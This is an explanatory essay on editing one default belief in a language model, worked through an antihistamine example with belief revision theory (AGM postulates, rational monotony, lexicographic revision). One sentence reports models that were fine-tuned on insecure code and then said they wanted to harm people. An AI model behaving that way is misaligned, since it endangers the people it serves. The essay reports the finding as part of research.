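# Correcting one belief in a language model without disturbing the others

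## What does it mean to correct one typical belief in a language model?

Belief revision is the study of how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with some of them. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the theory since the 1980s for idealised reasoners whose beliefs are sentences in a formal language. Since about 2021, engineers have faced a practical version of the problem in language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models contain mistakes and go out of date, and their developers would like to correct one belief without retraining the whole model or damaging its other beliefs. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) counted at least 17 papers on such editing in 2023 alone, and argued that the field had taken on both the goals and the unsolved problems of belief revision.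 That work mostly concerned single facts, such as the name of a singer's latest album. Beliefs about what is typically so, such as "birds fly", raise further questions because they have exceptions even before anyone corrects them.

### When a language model believes something

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. After "Antihistamines often make people feel", a model might give a high probability to "sleepy", a lower one to "better" and almost none to "purple". Together, these probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To write, the model picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it computes the distribution from the text, and a large model has billions of them.

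Developers set the weights in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text. In post-training, developers supply dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples, and it is the obvious tool for correcting a belief.

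Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that dictionaries and animal tracks in the snow carry information about the world without believing it. On their account, beliefs differ from other mental states, such as daydreams, because they are defective whenever they are false. The internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained do not meet this condition, since their function is to match the training text, whether or not it is true. Post-training that rewards truthful answers gives those states another function, so a model trained this way might well have beliefs.

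Hofweber and colleagues also propose a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim *p*. Ask "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all affirmative replies, *as(p)*, and of all negative ones, *ds(p)*. The strength of belief is then

*cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))*.

If affirmative replies get 0.6, negative ones 0.2 and evasions the remaining 0.2, the model believes *p* to degree 0.75.

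A model's answer to one wording of one question is weak evidence of a belief, though. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 requests to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number between 0 and 1, interpreted as a degree of belief, drives all 16 responses. For the most capable models, the number inferred from the probability answers predicted the decisions, and vice versa, ranking cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, and many of them had a higher threshold for acting when the same choice was presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder allow that a sceptic could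 accept these results and still deny that the number is a belief. This objection matters little for correcting a model, because a correction has to change the number whether or not it is called a belief.

Beliefs of equal strength can also differ in how easily they change. A model may support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the Oslo belief less stable. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), which gives this example, measures a belief's stability against the other statements the model does not reject. Stability is the share of those statements given which the belief stays above the model's threshold for believing. Across 12 models, median stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for medical indications (what a treatment is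 for), so someone correcting a belief about a medicine typically starts with a less stable belief than someone correcting a city's location. Among beliefs of matched strength, the less stable ones changed more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and domain.

A more basic question is whose belief is being corrected. The training text comes from countless authors who disagree with one another, and a model that predicts all of them well has learned to write as each of them would. Shanahan and colleagues, in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), describe the model as a simulator of characters with no authentic voice of its own. If they are right, an edit to "the model's belief" may only change what one character says. Hase and colleagues suggest that one possible reason edits fail to carry over from one context to another is that they don't indicate whose belief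 they are meant to change.

Post-training weakens the doubt because it gives one character, the Assistant, priority. Marks and colleagues hold that chatbot users mainly deal with this character, and that it makes sense to discuss its beliefs and values as we would those of a character in a novel. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), treat such personas as stable, recognisable profiles with broadly coherent beliefs. But the stability has limits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) documents a conversation in which the model Llama 3.3 70B drifts away from the Assistant while talking to a simulated user in distress. And when Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, differences in a model's reasoning from one attempt to the next accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities it gave.

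Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this doubt directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each of 15 historical characters, including Darwin, using 300 in-character answers per character. They then applied a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, to claims that the character would have accepted but that are false today, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. The model played the characters convincingly, but when challenged it defended their false claims only 14.2% of the time. A more intensive procedure, which trains the model to adopt a character from a written constitution, raised the probe score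 by 0.124 and the rate of defence to 62.3%. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. However, the gap between how convincingly the model played the characters and how rarely it defended their claims does not depend on the probe. It suggests that someone who fine-tunes a model on a corrected sentence, then checks only that sentence, could miss that the model won't defend it.

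A usable standard is that a model believes a claim to the extent that, in its ordinary Assistant role, it affirms the claim under many wordings, relies on it in advice and decisions, and does not drop it at the first objection.

### Facts, rules and defaults

A default generalisation, or default, is a belief about what is typically true that allows exceptions, such as "Birds fly". It differs from "Paris is in France", which states a fact about a single thing, and from "All dogs are mammals", a universal rule that one non-mammal dog would refute. The usual notation for a default is A ⇒ B, meaning "if A, then normally B".

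People still accept that "birds fly" even though penguins and nestlings do not. Delgrande, in *What's in a Default?*, explains why by distinguishing the default as a claim about birds in general from its use to draw a conclusion about one bird. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* describes. They can still accept the default, because it is about birds that are normal with respect to flight, and penguins are not.

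Delgrande rejects reading "normally" as "in most cases". One reason is that a common inference about defaults would then fail. From "birds normally fly" and "birds normally build nests", standard logics of defaults allow the conclusion that birds that build nests normally fly. But if 60 out of 100 birds fly and 60 build nests, as few as 20 might do both, in which case only a third of the nest-builders fly.

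Ordinary language is even looser about generalizations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* notes that people accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about one tick in a hundred does, and reject "humans are right-handed", although over 90% are. The tick sentence is true, but it is not a default in the sense used here because a typical tick does not carry the disease. The word "typically" rules out such cases.

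Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, distinguish "if A, normally B" from "normally, if A then B". The second is automatically true whenever A is normally false. On an ordinary day most people have taken no antihistamine, so "normally, a person has either taken no antihistamine or is drowsy" is true whatever the drug does. The same sentence ending in "is not drowsy" is also true, so a correction in this form would not contradict the belief that people who take an antihistamine are normally drowsy. The correction has to describe what is normal among people who took the drug, because one patient who stayed alert is only an exception.

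### A correction about antihistamines

Suppose a model holds three defaults about medicines:

- antihistamine ⇒ drowsiness
- antihistamine ⇒ relief of hay fever
- sedative ⇒ drowsiness

The model's developers want to reverse the first belief, so that the model believes antihistamines typically do *not* cause drowsiness, and keep the other two. Removing the first belief isn't enough, because a model that then answers "it depends" still hasn't adopted the new default.

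The example treats antihistamines as a single class to make it easier to see which beliefs a correction should affect. This is a simplification, not a guide to taking medicines. Britain's National Health Service divides antihistamines into those that make people sleepy, such as chlorphenamine and promethazine, and "non-drowsy" ones, such as cetirizine and loratadine, which can still cause drowsiness but do so less often. *Allergic rhinitis*, a review by the South African Allergic Rhinitis Working Group, attributes the difference to how much the drug acts in the brain. An accurate correction would therefore distinguish the older, more sedating drugs from the newer ones. The hay fever default also has exceptions, because the review finds that antihistamines work against itching, sneezing and a runny nose but do little for a blocked one.

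The model's other beliefs and habits fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | What a good correction does |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences of the corrected default | "People who have just taken an antihistamine should normally not drive" | Changes it |
| Other defaults about the same subject | "Antihistamines typically relieve hay fever" | Keeps it |
| Defaults about other subjects | "Sedatives typically cause drowsiness"; "birds fly" | Keeps them |
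| General conduct | Tone, honesty, readiness to admit doubt | Keeps it |

It is sometimes unclear whether a correction should change a related belief, such as "an antihistamine at bedtime typically helps people sleep". If the model believes this only because it thinks antihistamines cause drowsiness, the belief is a consequence of the one being corrected and should go too. If the model has separate grounds, such as reports from people with insomnia, the case for dropping it is weaker. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of background beliefs, because what a reasoner should conclude from new information depends on what it believed before, and nobody has a full list of a language model's prior beliefs. The same problem arises with "diphenhydramine typically causes drowsiness". Diphenhydramine is an older antihistamine, and a model can consistently believe that it causes drowsiness while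 antihistamines in general do not, just as it can believe that penguins do not fly while birds do. Whether the model should keep this belief after the correction depends on whether it was ever based on the belief about antihistamines in general.

The sedative default doesn't concern antihistamines, but it shares the word "drowsiness" with the corrected default. It is therefore a better test than "birds fly" of whether an edit disturbs other beliefs, because an edit could easily leave "birds fly" unchanged by luck.

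General conduct is on the list because training can shift it, even though it is not obviously a matter of belief. Marks and colleagues discuss models that were trained to write insecure code and then produced statements about wanting to harm people, and others that were trained on archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38. They explain both results by asking what sort of character would produce the training examples. By the same reasoning, documents that breezily deny a drug's side effects might suggest a speaker who is careless about safety.

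An edit can fail by changing too little or too much. It changes too little if the model now says that antihistamines do not cause drowsiness but still tells someone with hay fever not to drive because the tablet will make them sleepy. It changes too much if the model also denies that sedatives cause drowsiness, or that antihistamines help with hay fever. One edit can do both. Fine-tuning might teach a model to say "does not cause drowsiness" of any drug without changing its advice about driving, and making the edit stronger or weaker would not be enough to fix that.

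A bad result can have causes other than the editing method. Hase and colleagues list two: the model may already have been poor at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may still be imitating the people who wrote its training text. Even an unedited model changes its answers about medicines when challenged, so a tester needs to measure how much they changed before the correction as well as after it.

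## What do the AGM postulates and rational monotony require?

Judging whether an edit changed too much or too little requires a standard for what should have changed. Belief revision theory offers one in the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Their 1985 paper grew partly out of work on how legal codes change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, still describe the model as the field's dominant approach. The model consists of conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable revision should meet. Many different ways of revising meet them.

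The postulates concern plain statements, such as "Sam took an antihistamine". Defaults enter through what an agent would conclude about Sam from that statement.

### The eight postulates

An agent's belief set, K, contains everything it believes outright and everything that follows logically from those beliefs. No real reasoner draws every consequence, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. The notation is short:

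- Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X.
- K+p is the result of adding the statement p to K and removing nothing, so K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- K∗p is the belief set after revision by p, which may remove old beliefs to make room for p.
- ¬p means "not p", and p∧q means "p and q".

Suppose all an agent knows about Sam is that he has hay fever. It therefore believes what is typical: Sam has taken no antihistamine today, is alert and has had no relief from his symptoms. It has no opinion on whether he wears glasses. The postulates then require the following.

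1. Closure: K∗p = Cn(K∗p). The new belief set contains everything that follows from it. If the agent comes to believe that Sam took an antihistamine and that Sam is drowsy, it also believes the two together.
2. Success: p ∈ K∗p. The agent accepts the new information. On learning that Sam took an antihistamine, it believes that he did.
3. Inclusion: K∗p ⊆ K+p. The agent adds nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the new information together. Learning that Sam wears glasses gives it no new belief about which medicines he took.
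4. Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p. If the new information contradicts nothing, every old belief stays. Learning about the glasses doesn't cost the agent its belief that Sam is alert.
5. Consistency: K∗p is consistent if p is. On learning that Sam took an antihistamine, the agent drops its belief that he took none.
6. Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K∗p = K∗q. "Sam took an antihistamine" and "it is false that Sam took no antihistamine" have the same effect.
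7. Superexpansion: K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q. Anything the agent would conclude from "Sam took an antihistamine and it was a tablet" also follows if it first revises by "Sam took an antihistamine" and then simply adds "it was a tablet".
8. Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q). Suppose the agent, on learning that Sam took an antihistamine, would expect relief and would not rule out a tablet. Then it must also expect relief on learning both facts at once.

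The last two postulates are harder to grasp, but Hans Rott found a simpler equivalent. Given the first six postulates, the last two both hold exactly when revising by "p or q" always gives one of three results: the result of revising by p, the result of revising by q, or the beliefs those two results share. So if an agent would expect Sam to be drowsy on learning that he took an antihistamine, and also on learning that he took a sedative, it must expect him to be drowsy on learning that he took one or the other.

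According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial postulate because an agent may reasonably find some statements too implausible to accept. Success is less of a problem when developers correct a model, because they have already decided that the correction is right.

The postulates also assume that the agent was mistaken or uninformed about a world that has stayed the same. If the world has changed, the right response can differ. Suppose you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you it holds a book, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if they tell you they have just put a book there, a magazine may be there too. Similarly, the belief that antihistamines typically cause drowsiness might need correcting because they never did, or because newer drugs have replaced the ones that did. In the second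 case, AGM is the wrong theory for the change, and the model should still believe that antihistamines *used* to cause drowsiness.

### Revising by moving to the most plausible worlds

The postulates look like a miscellany, but a single picture lies behind them. Take all the worlds, meaning all the complete ways things could be, and rank them by plausibility. For Sam, three statements matter (whether he took an antihistamine, whether he is drowsy and whether he has relief), so there are eight worlds. One possible ranking is this:

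| Rank | Worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 (most plausible) | no antihistamine, alert, no relief |
| 1 | antihistamine, drowsy, relief; no antihistamine, drowsy, no relief; no antihistamine, alert, relief |
| 2 | antihistamine, alert, relief; antihistamine, drowsy, no relief; no antihistamine, drowsy, relief |
| 3 | antihistamine, alert, no relief |

The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds at rank 0. To revise by a statement, it discards the worlds where the statement is false, finds the most plausible of those left, and believes whatever is true in all of them. When it learns that Sam took an antihistamine, it discards four worlds. The most plausible remaining world is at rank 1, so the agent now believes that Sam is drowsy and has relief. If it had learned that Sam took an antihistamine and is alert, the most plausible remaining world would have been at rank 2, and it would still have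 believed that Sam has relief.

Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* states a theorem that Adam Grove proved in 1988: a way of revising beliefs satisfies the AGM postulates exactly when some plausibility ordering produces it by these steps. The ordering must be complete, meaning that for any two worlds, either one is more plausible or they tie. Also, if p is true in any world, at least one world where p is true must be as plausible as any other such world. This second condition always holds when there are finitely many worlds.

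An ordering of worlds by plausibility guarantees the seventh and eighth postulates. If some of the most plausible antihistamine worlds are tablet worlds, no other world with an antihistamine tablet can be more plausible than these, because it would also be an antihistamine world. So the most plausible worlds with an antihistamine tablet are exactly the tablet worlds among the most plausible antihistamine worlds, and everything the agent concluded about antihistamines holds in them.

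Conversely, when there are finitely many worlds, an agent's ordering can be recovered from its revisions. If the agent learns only that one of two worlds is the real one and settles on one of them, it ranks that world as more plausible. If it can't choose, the two tie. Nobody could run this test on every pair for a language model, since 30 basic statements already make over a billion worlds, so a tester can only sample the model's ordering through its answers to particular questions. Almeida and Casals note that AGM requires a preference structure of this kind but gives limited guidance on where to get one.

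### From revisions to defaults

The Ramsey test connects revision with defaults. It goes back to a suggestion by the philosopher F. P. Ramsey, and in the present notation it is

*A ⇒ B holds exactly when B ∈ K∗A.*

With the ranking above, "antihistamine ⇒ drowsiness" holds because the agent would believe Sam is drowsy after learning that he took an antihistamine. The agent knows so little about Sam that this amounts to a belief about antihistamines in general. If it had watched him take one yesterday and stay awake, its expectation might be about Sam alone.

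We can't simply add defaults accepted in this way to K. Gärdenfors proved in the 1980s that the Ramsey test would then conflict with a set of plausible postulates, because an agent that held all of another's beliefs and more would also have to accept all of the other's defaults. Suppose one agent believes only that Sam is alert. By Vacuity it would still believe this on learning that he took an antihistamine, so it accepts the default "antihistamine ⇒ alert". A second agent also believes that Sam is alert, and that he either took no antihistamine or is drowsy. On learning that he took one, it has to give something up, and it may well decide that he isn't alert. It would then lack a default that the first agent accepts, despite sharing the first agent's belief. Levi keeps the test but treats defaults as facts about how the agent would revise its beliefs, outside K, which suits a language model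 well enough.

The eighth postulate then becomes a rule about defaults. Freund and Lehmann (1994), in *Belief revision and rational inference*, give a short proof that if revision satisfies the AGM postulates, the resulting defaults satisfy rational monotony, meaning that if A ⇒ C holds and A ⇒ ¬B does not, then A∧B ⇒ C holds. For example, if "Sam took an antihistamine" (A) supports "Sam has relief from hay fever" (C) by default, and does not by default support the denial of "it was a tablet" (B), then A and B together still support C by default.

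1. Antihistamines typically relieve hay fever, so C ∈ K∗A.
2. Nothing suggests that antihistamines are usually not tablets, so ¬B ∉ K∗A.
3. By the eighth postulate, (K∗A)+B ⊆ K∗(A∧B).
4. C is in K∗A, so it is also in (K∗A)+B, which only adds to K∗A.
5. Therefore C ∈ K∗(A∧B), which means that antihistamine tablets typically relieve hay fever.

The inference depends mainly on the second step. If the agent believes that antihistamines are normally not injected, rational monotony doesn't determine whether injected ones relieve hay fever.

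A weaker rule, cautious monotony, lets the agent extend a conclusion about antihistamines to antihistamine tablets only if it believes that antihistamines are normally tablets. Rational monotony requires only that the agent not believe that antihistamines are normally something other than tablets.

Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, argue that any reasonable way of reasoning with defaults should satisfy rational monotony. They prove that a set of defaults satisfies it and the basic rules exactly when some ranking of worlds produces that set. They also use probabilities to support it. If each rank has a total probability ε times that of the rank before it, divided equally among its worlds, then for a finite ranking, A ⇒ B holds exactly when the probability of B given A approaches 1 as ε approaches zero. This reading avoids Delgrande's objection to "in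 most cases", because if nearly all birds fly and nearly all birds build nests, then nearly all birds that build nests fly.

Rational monotony can fail, however, when "normally" refers to a percentage, such as "at least 90% of the time". Suppose that of 100 antihistamine doses, 20 are tablets, and 8 doses fail to relieve hay fever, all of them tablets. Antihistamines then normally work, because 92% do. Only 80% are not tablets, which is too few to say that antihistamines are normally not tablets. Rational monotony therefore requires that tablets normally work, but they work only 60% of the time. An agent that tracked these frequencies perfectly would violate rational monotony, so a language model that violates it hasn't necessarily reasoned badly. Its "typically" may just be closer to a percentage than to a ranking.

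### One set of defaults at a time

Rational monotony relates the defaults an agent holds at a given moment to each other, but it doesn't determine which defaults the agent must keep when it corrects one of them. Freund and Lehmann observe that whenever a postulate compares two revisions, both start from the same belief set. They study how an agent learns facts while its defaults stay fixed, and leave the slower process of changing the defaults to other work.

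Our correction belongs to that slower process. After the edit, the model might still believe that antihistamines relieve hay fever and that sedatives cause drowsiness. Or it might now believe that antihistamines do nothing for hay fever and that sedatives leave people alert. A ranking of worlds can produce either result, so both can satisfy rational monotony, even though the second edit replaced two true beliefs with false ones. To tell them apart, we need a rule for changing the ranking itself, such as lexicographic revision.

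Rational monotony rules out some edits that change too little. Suppose the edited model denies that antihistamines typically cause drowsiness but still expects drowsiness from antihistamine tablets. Rational monotony allows this only if the model also believes that antihistamines are normally not tablets, which is unlikely. Likewise, the model may still expect drowsiness from diphenhydramine only if it believes that an antihistamine is normally some other drug.

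### How little the postulates guarantee

Even for plain statements, the postulates permit revisions that nobody would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an operation that satisfies them:

*K∗p = Cn({p}) if K contains ¬p; otherwise K∗p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).*

If the new information is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the agent keeps them all. If it contradicts any of them, the agent keeps only the new information and its consequences. Suppose an agent believes that Sam took no antihistamine and that Paris is in France. On learning that Sam took one, it would lose its belief about Paris, and it wouldn't expect Sam to be drowsy.

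This is called full-meet revision because, to make room for p, the agent takes all the largest subsets of K that don't imply ¬p and keeps only their intersection, or "meet". The worlds that fit K tie as most plausible, and all the others tie for second. This is a complete ordering, so by Grove's theorem the operation satisfies all eight postulates. But the agent treats all the worlds it has ruled out as equally plausible, and it has to choose among those worlds when a correction overturns a belief.

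Choosing just one of the largest subsets of K preserves as many old beliefs as possible, but this keeps too much. When the new information contradicts K, the agent is left with a single world, and so with an opinion on everything. On learning that Sam took an antihistamine, the agent would also gain an opinion about his glasses. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's compromise is for the agent to pick the best of the subsets and keep what they have in common. If it picks them by a consistent (transitive) preference, the result satisfies all eight postulates. Which beliefs the agent keeps then depends on that preference, which the postulates don't specify.

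Keeping as many beliefs as possible isn't always the right aim either. Freund and Lehmann imagine someone who believes it is raining in both Paris and Orléans and then learns that the sky over Paris is cloudless. This is logically consistent with rain in Orléans. But if Orléans is normally dry when Paris is cloudless, the person should conclude that it isn't raining there either. Similarly, an agent that believes Sam is alert and then learns he took an antihistamine should stop believing he is alert if it thinks the drug normally causes drowsiness, even though logic would let it keep both beliefs.

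The postulates can also require an agent to keep a belief it should drop. Lin describes an agent that believed A, learned B, and for no good reason switched to believing that A is false. It then learns C, which has nothing to do with A. Vacuity requires it to keep believing that A is false, but the rational response would be to notice the old mistake and undo it. Lin concludes that the postulates are poor rules for judging a single revision by an imperfect agent, and most theorists instead present them as conditions on perfect rationality. Language models are imperfect agents, so they can face the same problem. If an earlier edit gave a model the false belief that antihistamines don't relieve hay fever, a later edit that preserves all its other beliefs will preserve that error too.

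Full-meet revision is the more serious problem for using AGM as a test of locality, because it satisfies every postulate and can still erase beliefs unrelated to the correction. Protecting beliefs about other subjects requires a further condition, which theorists have added to the original eight postulates.

### Verdi, Bizet and Satie

The objection so far has been that the postulates are too weak, but the philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued in 1994 that rational monotony is too strong. His counterexample adapts older ones about counterfactuals by Quine and Ginsberg. In *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*, Strasser and Antonelli (2024) present it as follows.

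1. You believe that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French.
2. Consider what you would believe on learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. Perhaps both are French, or perhaps both are Italian, so you would suspend judgement about the two of them. You would still believe that Satie is French, because the news has nothing to do with him.
3. You would also no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, since Verdi might be French.
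4. So rational monotony applies. On learning both that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots and that Verdi and Satie are, you must still believe that Satie is French.
5. But these two facts together mean that all three composers share a nationality. They might all be French or all Italian, and it seems reasonable to suspend judgement about Satie as well.

Lin shows which assumption about plausibility is responsible. If everyone is either French or Italian, four worlds make Verdi and Bizet compatriots:

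| Verdi | Bizet | Satie | Old beliefs that turn out false |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | French | French | Verdi |
| Italian | Italian | French | Bizet |
| French | French | Italian | Verdi, Satie |
| Italian | Italian | Italian | Bizet, Satie |

Suppose one world is more plausible than another only if its errors are among the other's errors. Then the first two worlds in the table are the most plausible, and Satie is French in both. Learning that Verdi and Satie are compatriots leaves only the all-French world and the all-Italian one. Neither list of errors contains the other, so neither world is more plausible. You therefore suspend judgement about Satie, as Stalnaker says.

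A complete ordering rules this out. If you can't choose between the first two worlds, they must tie. The all-Italian world is less plausible than the second, because it contains the same error and one more, so it must also be less plausible than the first. You would then have to conclude that all three composers are French. The dispute is therefore about what it means to be unable to choose between two possibilities. Stalnaker's example succeeds if you have no way of comparing them, but fails if they are equally plausible.

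Giving up the eighth postulate may not be enough to accommodate the example. Lin has the agent learn the two facts one after the other. The second fact contradicts nothing the agent believes at that point, so Vacuity alone requires the agent to keep believing that Satie is French.

One reply is that the story leaves out relevant information. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013), in *When is an example a counterexample?*, credit Stalnaker himself with the general point, which he made about other supposed counterexamples to AGM. These often depend on unstated information about where the news came from or how the facts are connected. Once someone states it, the example may turn out to misapply the theory. In Pacuit and colleagues' own case, which involves repeated reports on two coins in boxes, whether a new report about one coin should change your mind about the other depends on whether you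 took the coins, and the reports, to be independent.

In the composers example, if you were 95% sure of each nationality and your possible mistakes were independent, then after learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, you should think Verdi is as likely to be French as Italian. Learning that Satie shares Verdi's nationality is therefore no evidence about Satie's, and you should remain 95% sure that he is French. On these assumptions, rational monotony gives the right answer and the intuition behind step 5 is mistaken. But if you were instead 89% sure about Verdi and 80% sure about each of the others, your confidence that Satie is French would fall from 80% to about two-thirds, which is a good reason to stop believing it outright.

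I find the example convincing as an objection to rational monotony as a universal law, but less so as a reason to abandon it for everyday defaults. Abandoning it would let a model drop reasonable expectations. In the weaker system Lin describes, which keeps cautious monotony and allows incomplete orderings, a model could believe that antihistamines relieve hay fever, have no view on whether they are usually tablets, and still not expect relief from the tablets. The composers example is convincing because it ties Satie's nationality to Verdi's just when Verdi's has come into doubt. Being told that an antihistamine is a tablet doesn't normally tie its effect on hay fever to anything doubtful, so a model would need some other reason to stop expecting relief.

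## What does lexicographic revision do to the other defaults?

An agent's defaults depend on its whole plausibility ordering, so correcting one of them means reordering worlds. The AGM postulates determine only which worlds are most plausible after a revision. For example, the agent from the last section believes that Sam took no antihistamine but would expect drowsiness and relief if he had. On learning that Sam wears glasses, it could keep all its beliefs, as Vacuity requires, and still reverse the order of the less plausible worlds. It would then expect antihistamines to leave people alert and still sneezing, without violating any AGM postulate.

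### Four conditions on the new ordering

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more postulates in 1997 to rule out changes like this. Booth and Meyer (2006), in *Admissible and Restrained Revision*, give them as conditions on pairs of worlds. Write x ≤ y if world x is at least as plausible as world y before the revision, and x < y if it is strictly more plausible. An asterisk marks the same relations afterwards. When an agent revises by A:

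1. If A is true in both x and y, then x ≤* y exactly when x ≤ y.
2. If A is false in both x and y, then x ≤* y exactly when x ≤ y.
3. If A is true in x and false in y, and x < y, then x <* y.
4. If A is true in x and false in y, and x ≤ y, then x ≤* y.

The first two postulates keep the news about glasses from changing the antihistamine defaults. Among the worlds where Sam wears glasses and took an antihistamine, the most plausible were those where he is drowsy and relieved, and they still are. The same holds among the worlds where he doesn't wear glasses. So the agent still expects drowsiness and relief if Sam took an antihistamine, whichever group now has the more plausible worlds. The other two postulates prevent news from making the worlds where it is true less plausible relative to those where it is false.

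*Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes all but the second as fairly uncontroversial. The second implies that if an agent revises by one statement and then by another that contradicts it, the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had never received the first. Suppose an agent learns that an adder and another component both work, and then that the other component doesn't. The second report contradicts the first, so the agent loses the belief that the adder works, unless it had other grounds for it. A developer who combines two claims in one correction faces the same risk, because a later edit that reverses one claim could also remove the other.

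*Incompatibilities between Iterated and Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision*, by Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, reports that the Darwiche–Pearl approach remains dominant despite its known shortcomings. The paper also examines the approach's conflict with the relevance axiom, the condition that new information about one subject should not change beliefs about separate subjects. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) applies the framework to machine learning.

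### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Many ways of reordering worlds satisfy the four postulates. The three best known all move the most plausible worlds where A is true to the front, as AGM requires, but treat the other worlds differently.

- **Natural revision** leaves all the other worlds in their old order.
- **Restrained revision** also keeps the old order, but where a world with A true ties with one with A false, it puts the first ahead.
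- **Lexicographic revision** puts every world where A is true ahead of every world where A is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

Among the methods that satisfy the postulates, natural revision changes the ordering least and lexicographic revision changes it most. In *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, Boutilier designed natural revision to disturb an agent's conditional beliefs as little as possible. This can make the new information too fragile, even though it seems ideal for an edit that should leave other defaults alone.

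Booth and Meyer retell Darwiche and Pearl's example of a strange animal. You take it for a bird, and as it comes closer you see that it is red. An expert then tells you it isn't a bird. You should still believe it is red, but under natural revision you lose that belief. Seeing red moved only the red-bird worlds to the front and left red and other colours tied among the non-birds. Restrained and lexicographic revision both keep the belief.

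Sometimes forgetting is correct, though. Liberatore (2023), in *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision*, imagines a man searching the streets for his lost cat. He hears meowing, then learns that the cat is safe in the station. He should still believe that he heard meowing. In another version, he sees something moving under a truck and takes it for a cat because his own is missing. He should drop that belief when he learns where his cat is. Both stories have the same form (believe x, believe y, then believe not-x), so no method can get both right unless its inputs differ. In the second story, Liberatore would give the method a conditional, "if my cat is outside, that is a cat".

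Lexicographic revision has the opposite weakness. In Booth and Meyer's example, you see a red creature in a wildlife park, too far away to identify. A local tells you that if it is red, it's a bird. It comes closer and clearly isn't a bird. You should trust your eyes and still believe it is red. But lexicographic revision ranks the local's remark above your earlier observation because the remark came later, so you conclude that the creature isn't red.

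Restrained revision gets the wildlife park right but has another problem. Suppose you believe that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. You get persuasive evidence against John, then persuasive evidence against Mary. Restrained revision makes you conclude that Mary did it and John did not. Darwiche and Pearl thought you should conclude that both did, which is the result lexicographic revision gives. Booth and Meyer reply that this conclusion assumes newer evidence deserves more weight, which the wildlife park shows isn't always true.

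### Where the starting order comes from

To apply these methods to the antihistamine example, we need an initial ordering. Let a stand for "Sam has taken an antihistamine", d for "Sam is drowsy" and h for "Sam has relief from hay fever". The agent holds two defaults, a ⇒ d and a ⇒ h. Unlike the agent in the last section, it has no opinion about whether a is true.

Lehmann's *Another perspective on Default Reasoning* gives a way to build the ordering, called the lexicographic closure. The closure determines which other defaults follow from a fixed list, so it isn't a kind of revision. Lexicographic revision produces a new ordering from an existing one and some new information.

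A world violates a default A ⇒ B if A is true there and B is false. The closure ranks worlds by the defaults they violate, comparing the highest-priority defaults first and counting violations at each level of priority. Defaults about exceptional classes have higher priority, so a default about penguins outranks one about birds. Here neither default concerns an exception, and a simple count is enough:

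| Rank | Worlds | Defaults violated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the four not-a worlds; a, d, h | 0 |
| 1 | a, d, not-h; a, not-d, h | 1 |
| 2 | a, not-d, not-h | 2 |

The ordering implies more than the two listed defaults. Someone who took an antihistamine and stayed alert is an exception to one default, but the agent still expects relief, because a, not-d, h outranks a, not-d, not-h. Lehmann calls this the presumption of independence, meaning that an exception to one default is no reason to expect an exception to another. Under an older construction, the rational closure, the agent gives up both defaults once either fails.

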